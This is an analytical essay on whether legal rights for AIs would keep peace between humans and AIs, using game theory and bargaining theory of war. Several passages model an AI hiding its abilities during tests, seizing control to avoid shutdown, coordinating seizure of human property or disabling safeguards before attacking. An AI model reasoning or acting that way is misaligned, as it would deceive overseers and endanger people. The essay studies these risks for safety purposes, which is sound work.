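| **End** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **Default** | 0, 10 | 2, 2 | 11, 10 |
| **Perform** | 0, 10 | 10, 11 | 12, 12 |

The published table gives the lone defaulter 11 and the other side 10, but by the rules in the text these should be swapped. The result still holds because both numbers are below 12.

Performing in every round is an equilibrium, but so is ending the game immediately. Salib and Goldstein choose the first because they consider it risk-dominant, meaning safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do. With these payoffs, however, performing is no safer than ending the game.

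Trade survives in a game with a known last round because an attacker forfeits its earlier gains. A player who already has 8 would finish with 10 by attacking and 12 by trading once more. If the attacker could keep the 8, it would finish with 18, and the last round would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether an attacker would forfeit those gains depends on what they are. War might destroy accumulated wealth, but an AI that had already spent its computing power on finding prime numbers would still have the primes.

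### What the main result assumes

Salib told Filan that the proposal is not "one weird trick that solves AI risk", and that the model can go wrong in several ways. The 1,667-round result rests on these assumptions:

- A trade years from now counts for as much as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later rounds would in general only increase the number of rounds needed, but that is true only of slight discounting. With heavy discounting the total never reaches 5000.
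- Nobody can identify the last round. Salib and Goldstein state that the cooperative equilibrium needs a game without a predetermined end, and Salib told Filan that a war both sides could see coming would start now, unless it was so remote that it didn't enter their calculations.
- The gains from trade continue. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing left to offer, private-law rights would "generate no human safety".
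- The players know the payoffs, act rationally, and expect the same of each other. If either side doubts this, it may attack to avoid being caught off guard. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself help, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

### Why contract rights need property and tort rights

The right to make contracts would not help an AI much on its own. If the AI couldn't own property, including money, its owner or the government could take whatever it earned from a contract, even after the customer had paid in full or a court had ruled in the AI's favour. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs also have the right to hold property.

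Salib and Goldstein also include the right to sue in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm, among the rights they propose for AIs. If humans were free to destroy an AI, they could offer to leave it alone in return for its work, and the AI would be agreeing under threat. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the Portuguese Inquisition, which could seize all of a victim's assets and singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who explains that foreigners who had given credit to a Portuguese merchant couldn't recover it if the Inquisition imprisoned him, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. An AI's human customers could face the same problem if its owner were free to delete it halfway through a job.

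Tort rights largely overlap with rights against deletion. They would allow an AI to claim compensation for deliberate or careless harm to itself or its property. But an AI with the full set of private-law rights could also use its time and earnings for its own goals, so it would have more to lose from a war than an AI that was only safe from deletion.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs must be able to sue for deliberate harm, but perhaps not for carelessness, since AIs might be so good at taking precautions that it would be more efficient to let them protect themselves. They add that AIs would need a fair hearing in court, because a right to enforce a contract would be of little use without one.

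Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights such as voting and free speech. If politics is mainly a contest over public money, giving AIs the vote would transfer value from humans, as rights against deletion would, and humans would be similarly tempted to withdraw it. But AIs without a vote might worry that a future government would tax them until their property was worthless. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants, who can't vote in federal elections, and that few governments tax such groups that heavily, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. In 2024 they had gone further and called political rights "likely superfluous" for reducing AI risk.

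### Rights that AIs should not have

Some rights that help humans live together could make AIs more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would withhold three of them.

The first is a right to self-improvement. Some American state constitutions guarantee people an education, but people learn slowly, and an AI might increase its abilities very quickly. That could suddenly change the payoffs that peace depends on. Humans who expected an AI to become far more powerful than them would also be less likely to keep honouring its other rights.

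They would also deny AIs a right to reproduce. Raising a child takes years of effort, which limits how fast the human population can grow, but copying an AI is as easy as copying a file. Without oversight, AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over. If the copies coordinated, trade with humans might no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace.

Finally, an AI with a broad right to privacy could secretly develop dangerous abilities. Even if it didn't, its privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong it was, and two sides that can't estimate their chances in a war find it harder to agree on a compromise that both prefer to fighting.

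Withholding these rights would not by itself prevent the conduct. In the vaccine bargain, the AI may use its computing power as it likes, so it could run more copies of itself or train a stronger successor. Humans would have to prohibit such uses and detect them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts should continue to recognise an AI's contracts, property and tort claims only if it doesn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. Ordinary damages would be too weak a penalty, because an AI that secretly improves itself may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much closer the violation brought the AI to being too powerful to govern. They also warn against setting penalties so high that AIs could no longer trade productively, since trade gives AIs a reason to keep the peace.

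## The view that shared property institutions would keep the peace

In Salib and Goldstein's model, contracts protect humans only while an AI expects to gain by trading with them. Some other advocates of economic rights for AIs expect peace to come largely from the AIs' dealings with one another. If many AIs own property under the same laws as humans, each has a reason to keep those laws working, even if it has no use for human labour.

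The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, compared living in a future of vastly more capable robots to retiring to a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell there, and it matters more that the locals respect property than that they share the retiree's values. Hanson thought humans could prosper among such robots if the robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

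### Why an AI might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi develops this idea in more detail in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Filan, he said the rights should go to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. Humans might do no work and live off their investments.

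Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion even without federal holdings. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and would easily win a civil war. They refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next. There would also be less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing.

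When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to figures that Assadi gave Filan. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures probably explain only part of the collapse.

Assadi denies that respect for property depends on human instinct. Hunter-gatherer bands often expect a skilled hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses. Large societies protect property because it is useful to them, so an AI without human instincts could have the same reason to protect it. In game-theoretic terms, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect others to follow it.

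AIs would abandon this focal point only for one that suited them better. Assadi considers three: property for a single superintelligent AI, property for the AIs that are best at coordinating, and property for AIs alone. He concedes that his proposal fails in the first case, since an AI that outgrew the whole economy would have no fellow owners to alarm. This might happen if AIs improved their own software at an accelerating rate. In the model he uses, that requires software efficiency to double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. He thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI research has met that condition. But he puts the chance of such acceleration at only 5–10%, because the AIs would have to manage with existing chips and produce all their own data.

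Salib and Goldstein take an AI's goals as given, while Assadi expects property rights to influence which AIs companies build. A company can't recover its training costs from an AI that keeps its wages, so it would try to build one that chose to hand them over. If nobody knew how to do that, companies would have little reason to build AIs, and Assadi accepts that his proposal would then amount to a pause. Filan asked why humans would need the protection of property rights if companies could train such AIs. Assadi replied that later generations of AIs might drift away from the goals of the first.

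### Barnett's proposal to bring AIs into the legal order

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* starts with misaligned AIs that are too weak to seize power. To avoid being modified or shut down, such an AI might hide its goals, try to escape or ask for its freedom. Humans who always refuse must keep outwitting ever more capable systems. Barnett proposes letting AIs that ask for freedom own themselves and make contracts, while humans keep some technical controls.

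Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only paperclips. If it stole them, humans might deactivate it, and it would get no more. If it can own money, it can earn some and buy paperclips openly. A critic commented that an AI with property might still start a pandemic to get even more paperclips if it thought it could avoid being caught. Barnett answered that surviving humans would retaliate while they still controlled most of the physical world, and that once they no longer did, AIs would have little reason to remove them.

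Barnett also expects AIs to develop norms like those that protect the elderly, whom people look after partly because they will grow old themselves. An AI might spare less capable beings because it could one day be the less capable one. The critic thought this comparison misleading, arguing that human norms are stable because nearly everyone cares about following them and people punish the few who don't, even when doing so hurts them. If most AIs cared only about their own goals, somebody would have to impose the rules by force, and the enforcers might join in robbing the less capable.

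### What changes when there are many owners

Salib and Goldstein treat each side as a single player, much as theorists of war treat a state as a single decision-maker. For the AI side, they suggest that identical copies might act together and that the first AGI might draw investment away from any others. The second reason looks weaker, since rival companies are still racing to build AGI.

Suppose instead that there are 100 AIs with different goals. Each owns property worth 10, and humans own 200 between them. Seizing the human property takes at least 80 AIs, who share the proceeds equally. If the seizure succeeds, property becomes less secure, and every AI expects to lose 3 of its original 10. An AI that attempts a seizure and fails loses everything. A single AI then faces these payoffs:

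| | No other AI joins | Every other AI joins |
|---|---|---|
| **AI joins the seizure** | 0 | 9 |
| **AI stays out** | 10 | 7 |

If all 100 take part, each gains 2 and loses 3, so all are worse off than if they had left humans alone. But an AI that expects the others to go ahead does better to join them, because it will suffer the loss anyway and joining gets it a share of the proceeds. Restraint by all and seizure by all are therefore both stable, as are peace and war in Salib and Goldstein's game of trade or attack. Shared property gives AIs a reason for restraint, but each must still expect the others to hold back.

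The result also depends on how many AIs a seizure requires and whether they share a goal. If 60 were enough, each of them would gain 3.33 and lose 3, so each would come out ahead. If the 100 AIs were copies with a single goal, they would have nothing to fear from one another. They would weigh the 200 only against their losses from fighting and from lost trade with humans, as in the two-player model.

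Owning little could help protect humans. If they owned 20 instead of 200, a seizure by all 100 AIs would bring each AI only 0.2, and an expected loss of more than 2% of its own property would outweigh that gain. This supports Barnett's point that destroying a weaker group is easier but brings less benefit.

Rights might also increase the number of independent AIs. *Personhood for digital minds is good* (Harsimony, 2026) argues that a larger number would make it harder for any one actor to impose its will. But it would also add potential thieves. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that the first theft could set off others. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one theft would be about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the property system.

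### If AIs coordinate far better than humans

AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would make such coordination possible, because even rational parties may be unable to prove what they know or commit themselves to future actions. AIs could show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are too opaque for this to establish what they will do. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a flaw in that AI.

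AIs might still coordinate well enough to leave humans out. People don't trade with ants, and Filan suggested that humans might seem just as limited to advanced AIs. Assadi replied with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace that people would gladly hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand the offer. Humans can understand an offer even if they can't follow everything an AI does. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't seize his business. Assadi attributes this to both having started out in the same property system. The ice-cream seller also lives under a government that can overrule Amazon, and humans might have no such protection against AIs.

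Filan then asked about the animals that people eat. If the fear of being next protects the weak, people who expect to share the world with more capable AIs should already be sparing pigs to set a good precedent. Yet Filan estimated that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He admitted that the argument might give him a reason to become vegetarian again.

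### If AIs take only human property

Even AIs that coordinated no better than humans might settle on a simple rule, such as taking property only from humans. Filan pointed out that other Americans can easily imagine being in the Alaskans' position, but that productive AIs might not compare themselves with humans who produced nothing. Assadi answered that newer models will eventually make today's useful AIs obsolete too, and those AIs will then have to live on their savings. A rule that unproductive owners lose their property would threaten all of them.

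Filan asked about AIs that would never become obsolete. If they did 60% of all work and weaker AIs did the rest, they could rob the weaker AIs as well as the humans, and run copies of themselves on the seized computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might go on strike, demand higher wages or destroy their computers before losing them. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the stronger AIs would have to build replacements. Filan replied that owners would probably protect valuable computers better, and the two agreed that the question was open.

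Assadi also argues that denying AIs rights would encourage them to unite against humans, because they would share a grievance. He cites Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804, after a successful slave revolt. If AIs had rights, they might instead side with some humans in disputes with other humans and AIs.

### The Tasmanians and the Cherokees

British settlers in Tasmania respected property among themselves, but they still dispossessed the island's inhabitants. By Assadi's account, rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had gradually lost many technologies. The Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no government they could negotiate with. Many Tasmanians died in scattered fighting with the settlers, and most of the survivors died after being moved to a penal colony, though some descendants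 survive. Assadi considers this the most plausible case of a stronger people benefiting from taking everything from a weaker one.

Assadi gave Filan two reasons to expect a different outcome with AIs. The settlers had far more advanced technology than the Tasmanians, and the two groups had never shared a property system. When Filan said that AIs might eventually be just as far ahead of humans, Assadi replied that humans and AIs would have shared a system for a long time by then. He expects a long period of working together because AIs' skills are so uneven. Consistent with this, AIs do much better at software than at ordinary office work. But his argument depends on dispossession making others fear for their own property, and nothing in his account suggests that dispossessing the Tasmanians made settlers fear for their farms.

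The Cherokees are a harder case for his second reason. They had treaties with the federal government and had adopted American farming methods and a system of government similar to the American one, but Andrew Jackson's administration still expelled them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a failure to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He also argues that the policy was a serious mistake, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and fought instead. This suggests the expulsion was unwise, but it doesn't show that American owners became less secure.

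Assadi doesn't expect property law to protect humans completely. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy pressed tribes to give up most of their land in return for tools or training in modern farming. Assadi told Filan that this policy was economically rational, though he didn't call it just. Humans could similarly lose a great deal but still survive and own property. Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

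### What evidence would favour this view

The two accounts make different predictions about humans who have nothing left to sell. In the two-player model, AIs have less reason to spare these people once trade ends. If AIs respect human property in order to protect their own, they should continue to respect it, but become less careful if nothing that happens to humans can affect what the AIs own.

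Researchers could test this in a simulated economy where AIs from several developers have separate accounts and different goals, and can vote to empty the account of a human who has nothing to trade. In one version, any account could be the next target. In the other, the rules would permanently protect the AIs' accounts. Sparing the human only in the first version would favour Assadi's view. If the AIs robbed the human in both, and AIs from rival developers cooperated as readily as copies of one model, that would favour the two-player model. If they spared the human in both, their training might have made them considerate, which neither theory relies on.

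## The view that shifting power and hidden information cause war

War leaves two sides with less to divide. If both can foresee roughly how it would end, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. Theorists who study war as a form of bargaining therefore ask what stops the two sides from agreeing.

Salib and Goldstein give an example adapted from Christopher Blattman's book *Why We Fight*. Humans and AIs compete over a stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both sides would do better with any split between 40/60 and 60/40 than with war, and theorists call this the bargaining range.

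Both sides can prefer a deal to war even when one is stronger. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, an AI with a 70% chance of winning would expect 56% from fighting, and humans would expect 24%. Both would then prefer any division that gave the AI between 56% and 76%. In general, a side that wins with probability *p* when war destroys a share *d* will accept anything above *p*(1 − *d*), and the range of divisions both sides prefer to war is always *d* wide. A stronger side can demand more, but its strength alone doesn't explain why the two would fight.

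The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Rational leaders might still fight for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or intentions and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep to a deal. Fearon also considered disputes over things that are hard to split, such as a holy site. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that the two sides could award such a thing by lottery, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

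Goldstein (2025) applied this theory to AGIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and concluded that war with humanity is relatively likely even if both sides act rationally.

### Hidden information

Suppose humans make an AI a single offer without knowing how strong it is. They think its chance of winning a war is either 30% or 70%, with equal probability, while the AI knows which. If war destroys 20% of the resources, a weak AI will accept 24% and a strong one will accept 56%. Humans can choose between these two offers:

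| Humans offer | If the AI is weak | If the AI is strong | Humans' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | It accepts, and humans keep 76% | It fights, and humans expect 24% | 50% |
| 56% | It accepts, and humans keep 44% | It accepts, and humans keep 44% | 44% |

Humans do better on average with the low offer, although it leads to war half the time. They would make the generous offer only if they put the probability that the AI was strong above about 62%. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return.

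The AI can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. A weak AI would make the same announcement, because it would get 56% instead of 24% if humans believed it. A strong AI could prove its strength by showing how it would attack, but that would help humans prepare.

War can also follow if each side is too confident of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, an AI that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning will want at least 64% of them, and humans who put their own chance at 60% will want at least 48%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division satisfies both. With losses of that size, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

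Goldstein gives several reasons why humans would find it unusually hard to judge their chances in a war against AIs. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and one might be decided by control of computer networks instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI. Researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals, and the systems may behave differently in a war than they did in testing.

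Uncertainty alone needn't lead to war, since both sides might be equally uncertain and agree that the odds are even. Goldstein gives reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AIs as obedient tools may not take the possibility of losing seriously. Bluffing may also work better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against.

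Humans have one advantage that states lack, which is that developers can run thousands of tests on a copy of an AI, while a general can't do this with an enemy's army. The tests are less informative if the AI recognises them and hides its abilities, which it would have reason to do if it expected humans to shut it down for being too capable. Goldstein recommends better measurement of military abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI systems.

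Better information would not always prevent a war. Powell points out that Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. If this uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more would have helped them find an offer he would accept. Instead, Britain became increasingly sure that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give, and then it fought. Tests that revealed an AI's goals could similarly convince humans to attack it.

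Hidden information also does not explain long wars well. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Even when hidden information causes a war, that war may be impossible to predict. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a given war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, humans make the same low offer whichever AI they face, and whether war follows depends on which AI it is.

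### Shifting power

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. The weaker side might offer generous terms today, but it can demand more once it is strong. The stronger side can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage. Historians and political scientists call this a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

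To see when this happens, suppose that the disputed resources yield 1 in each round. A war permanently destroys a share *d* of this, and the winner takes the rest in every round. Humans would win a war now with probability *p*, but from the next round on only with probability *q*. They value each round at δ times the one before it, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

If humans fight now, they can expect *p*(1 − *d*) a round. If they wait, they can at best have all of this round's resources. From then on, a stronger AI need only give them *q*(1 − *d*), because that is all they could expect from a later war. The present round makes up a share 1 − δ of the value of all rounds together, so humans attack now if

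*p*(1 − *d*) > (1 − δ) + δ*q*(1 − *d*)

Suppose war destroys 20% of the resources, the discount factor δ is 0.95, and humans' chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%. Fighting now brings humans 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a round. Waiting brings them at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.278, so they attack. Both sides would do better if humans received 60% of the resources in every round. The AI could sincerely promise this, but nothing would make it keep the promise after it became stronger.

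This calculation assumes that after the shift the AI takes everything saved by avoiding war. Powell instead lets the declining side make the offers in every round. Humans then have to give the AI only the 56% it could expect from a war, and they keep 44%. Waiting is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.468 to humans, which is still less than the 0.56 they expect from fighting now. Letting humans make the offers weakens their reason for war, but with these numbers war still follows.

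The speed of the shift matters too. With a discount factor of 0.95, receiving 1 unit of resources every round is worth 20 in total, and fighting now is worth 11.2 to humans. If their chance of winning suddenly fell from 70% to 30%, a war one round later would be worth only 4.56 to them today. To make waiting worthwhile, the AI would have to give humans 6.64 this round, but only 1 is available.

If humans' chance of winning instead fell by two percentage points a round for 20 rounds, they would lose much less by waiting one round. The AI could keep the peace by giving them about 86% of this round's resources, and slightly less in each later round. War would never break out, but in bargaining theory a peaceful outcome can still be very poor for the declining side. Here, humans would end up weak and might then keep only 24% of the resources.

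Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly, and perhaps suddenly. Developers can make AI systems more capable fairly predictably by training them with more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AIs that improve other AIs could speed up progress. Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. However, the argument depends on an AI's chance of winning a war, which would not necessarily rise as suddenly as its test scores.

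A preventive war by humans might look like an ordinary shutdown. If humans acted just before an AI became hard to control, they would have a high chance of success and could expect little destruction. An AI that understood this would try to conceal its progress until the danger had passed. Humans who suspected concealment might then shut down AIs that weren't growing stronger.

### When the AI is the declining side

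An AI may also expect its position to get worse, because its owner can replace it at any time. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) modelled an AI that receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running and has a discount factor of 0.99. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 to it. Seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so it gains by seizing control if those losses are less than about 49.

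Saklakov assumes that such an attempt always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would attack only if its chance of success were better than 51%, even if attacking involved no other losses. Making shutdown less likely would raise this threshold. With a 0.1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating would be worth about 91 and the threshold would be 92%.

This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that an AI with a secure future is safer than one awaiting deletion. But humans must also want to leave the AI alone. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by trying to take over, no peace is stable, because humans who foresee the attempt will act first.

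### Surprise attacks and bargains that change the balance

Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can lead to war in much the same way as a rising opponent, because a side that holds back gives the other the chance to strike and so becomes weaker. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the resources and that whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Each side can then expect 56% of the original resources from a surprise attack, and no division gives both sides that much. With that much destruction, the problem arises whenever the side that strikes first wins more than 62.5% of the time.

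Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are agreements to let an AI improve itself or to let humans keep a working off-switch. Each would make one side stronger in later negotiations. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat.

Bargaining theory gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Powell discusses Fearon's model of two states negotiating over territory that also makes its owner stronger. The states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength. Powell finds that if war destroys a fifth of the resources, a single concession is sure to cause a war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Humans could sell computing power to an AI in small amounts, and most sales would presumably have little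 effect. The danger would come from a sale that suddenly gave the AI a new ability. An off-switch is harder to divide into small concessions because it either works or doesn't.

Goldstein also worries that nothing would keep a war between humans and AIs limited. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each has something similar to protect, but AIs might have no cities or civilians. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, so both have more reason to avoid a total war. If they expect one, each should accept any settlement that gives it more than 10%, and the bargaining range widens from splits between 40/60 and 60/40 to splits between 10/90 and 90/10. The lack of limits is therefore a good reason to fear a war that starts by mistake, but a weaker reason to expect either side to start one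 deliberately.

### Whether trade prevents preventive war

Salib and Goldstein discuss preventive war under the name "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' rising power. They argue that the trap undermines rights against deletion, but that contract rights avoid it because trade makes both sides richer. Their model can't confirm this, since its payoffs from attacking are fixed.

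In the example where humans' chance of winning falls from 70% to 30%, trade can prevent a war if it gives humans enough to make up for their weaker position. They can expect 0.56 a round from fighting now and 0.278 from waiting, so trade must bring them more than 0.282 a round. That is over a quarter of everything the disputed resources yield. It must also continue to bring them this much after the AI has become stronger:

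| What happens after the shift | Trade gains humans need per round |
|---|---|
| Humans keep their trade gains and everything else that peace saves | 0.09 |
| Humans keep their trade gains, but the AI takes everything else that peace saves | 0.28 |
| The AI also takes half of humans' trade gains | 0.54 |
| The AI also takes all of humans' trade gains | 5.64 |

In the last row, humans benefit from trade only in the first round, so that round would have to bring them more than five times what the disputed resources yield.

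So Salib and Goldstein's claim is too strong. Making both sides richer doesn't by itself avoid the trap, because a stronger AI could use the threat of war to claim the new wealth as well as the old. Whether it would depends partly on whether AIs compete with each other. If many AIs compete for human customers, one that demands unreasonable terms will lose business to the others. If a single AI makes everything humans want to buy, or all the AIs act together, competition gives humans no protection.

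Goldstein mentions another reason for hope from research on rising powers. A rising state that is content with its position, for instance because it trades profitably with the leading state, may have less reason to demand new terms. This could apply to AIs, but humans would have to be confident that the AIs were content before power shifted, and contentment is hard to verify.

Trade might also make the shift in power larger, because an AI could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. If this lowered humans' later chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the gains they would need from trade to keep the peace would rise from 0.28 to 0.43 a round. Contracts could therefore give humans a stronger reason to attack early as well as a reason to keep the peace.

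### Trading now and attacking later

An AI with a 30% chance of winning a war can trade honestly, save its earnings, buy computing power or weapons, and reconsider war when its chance has risen to 90%. Its expected share of the resources from a war would then be 72%. Humans could infer little about its next move from its years of honest dealing, because an AI that meant to attack later would have behaved the same way.

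The AI might not need to attack, because humans would by then expect only 8% from a war and would probably accept very bad terms to avoid one. That would count as peace in bargaining theory, but it would not be the lasting and profitable trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs could use contract rights to gain power, but argue that an AI would need a great deal of power before attacking became more attractive than trading. It would have to win with little loss or risk, and before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. They also doubt that rights would turn many harmless AIs into dangerous ones. An AI that needed only some extra resources to threaten humanity could already try to get them by persuading people to help it, making promises, or copying itself across the internet.

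This reply shows that withholding rights would not make such an AI safe. But a bank account and enforceable contracts would still be much easier ways to gather resources than fraud or escape. However, legal trade leaves records, so humans could notice an AI buying unusual amounts of computing power, whereas an escaped AI would try to hide what it was doing.

Salib and Goldstein also rely on the duties they attach to these rights. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous would lose the rights. They cite an earlier paper in which Salib argues that AIs would have their own reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.

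In the example of preventive war, such duties would limit how far humans' chance of winning falls. If trade brought humans nothing and a stronger AI took everything that peace saved, humans would attack unless their chance stayed above about 67%, so even a fall from 70% to 65% would lead them to attack. If humans could count on 0.1 a round from trade, they would keep the peace as long as their chance stayed above about 54%. Duties and trade therefore support each other, because the more humans gain from trade, the larger the shift in power they can tolerate.

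The duties would have to work before the AI became too strong, since afterwards nobody could enforce them. Humans would need to detect small violations early, in systems whose abilities are hard to measure. Duties on AIs also wouldn't stop companies from training more powerful AIs. Competition between companies could shift power as quickly as an AI's secret self-improvement, even if every AI obeyed the law. Goldstein's proposal to cap AI capabilities would cover this case, but only if governments could make the companies comply.

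Humans could also spend some of their gains from trade on defence. If their defences improved as fast as AIs grew stronger, the balance of power need not shift. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest a more drastic measure, a "dead hand" that could destroy resources AIs value if they ever took over. It is modelled on a Soviet system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders were dead. If the dead hand destroyed half of what would otherwise have survived the war, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would expect 36% instead of 72%. But a false alarm could be catastrophic, and an AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking.

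Permanent defence can be expensive enough to make war tempting. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may prefer to fight once if winning would free it from paying for deterrence forever. Suppose that humans and AIs each hold half of the resources, and each side could expect to have 40% after a war. If humans had to spend more than a fifth of their half on deterrence, they would have less than that 40% left.

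The kind of defence matters as well as its cost. Weapons that could destroy an AI's computers would protect humans, but they would also make a human surprise attack more dangerous and give the AI a reason to strike first. Vaccine stockpiles and more secure computer networks would make an attack by the AI less likely to succeed, and they would not threaten the AI.

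## The view that contract rights would not restrain a stronger AI

Two sides can usually bargain because war would destroy part of what they both want. An AI that could win quickly and do little damage would lose almost nothing by fighting, so it would have little reason to settle for less than everything. Some people who work on AI risk expect misaligned AIs to become that strong with or without legal rights. Others think legal rights would help them do so.

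### Winning at little cost

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could take everything while losing little. An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the disputed resources can expect to get about 98% of them by fighting. If humans hold a fifth of the resources in peacetime, the AI has 80%, so trade with humans would have to be worth another 18% to it to make peace the better choice. As victory becomes more certain and less destructive, that figure approaches 20%, and the AI would gain by sparing humans only if trading with them were worth more to it than everything they owned.

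A long future doesn't necessarily make peace more attractive to an AI than attack. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the gains from trade add up round after round, while an attack brings a single prize of 5000. But an AI that seized the world's power stations would get their output every year, just as it would get the profits from trade every year if it kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein accept that neither losses from war nor the end of trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, but they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong for neither to matter. Even humans close to defeat might destroy what the AI wanted, as retreating armies burn their own crops, and the AI could still gain from trade by leaving its least valuable work to humans.

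This condition is too strict. By Salib and Goldstein's own account, what matters is whether victory is worth more to the AI than cooperation, and that can happen well before war becomes free or trade becomes useless. For example, an AI with a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of the resources can expect 85.5% of them from fighting, if the winner takes all that remain. If it holds 60% in peacetime and trade with humans is worth another 10%, peace is worth only 70%, so it gains by attacking even though it runs a 10% risk of destruction and gives up profitable trade. Humans could still keep the peace by handing over another 15.5% of the resources, but they would have to hand over more each time the AI grew stronger.

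### Legal personhood as a route to power

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argue that almost any rights for AIs would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They distinguish the natural personhood of human beings from the "juristic" personhood that the law gives to companies. They would deny AIs natural personhood mainly because they think current systems lack the right kind of consciousness. Their objection to juristic personhood is about control, and it applies directly to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights that companies already have.

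Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, summarises the argument that granting rights to AIs means giving up some control over them, because rights exist to free their holders from control and give them power to act. People also see AIs as human far more readily than they do companies, and AIs can argue for their own rights. Hoel expects some AIs, conscious or not, to use whatever rights they get to press for more, until they have nearly everything a human has. Even a single right could have extreme effects because AIs can copy themselves. If they could vote, for example, they would soon outnumber human voters.

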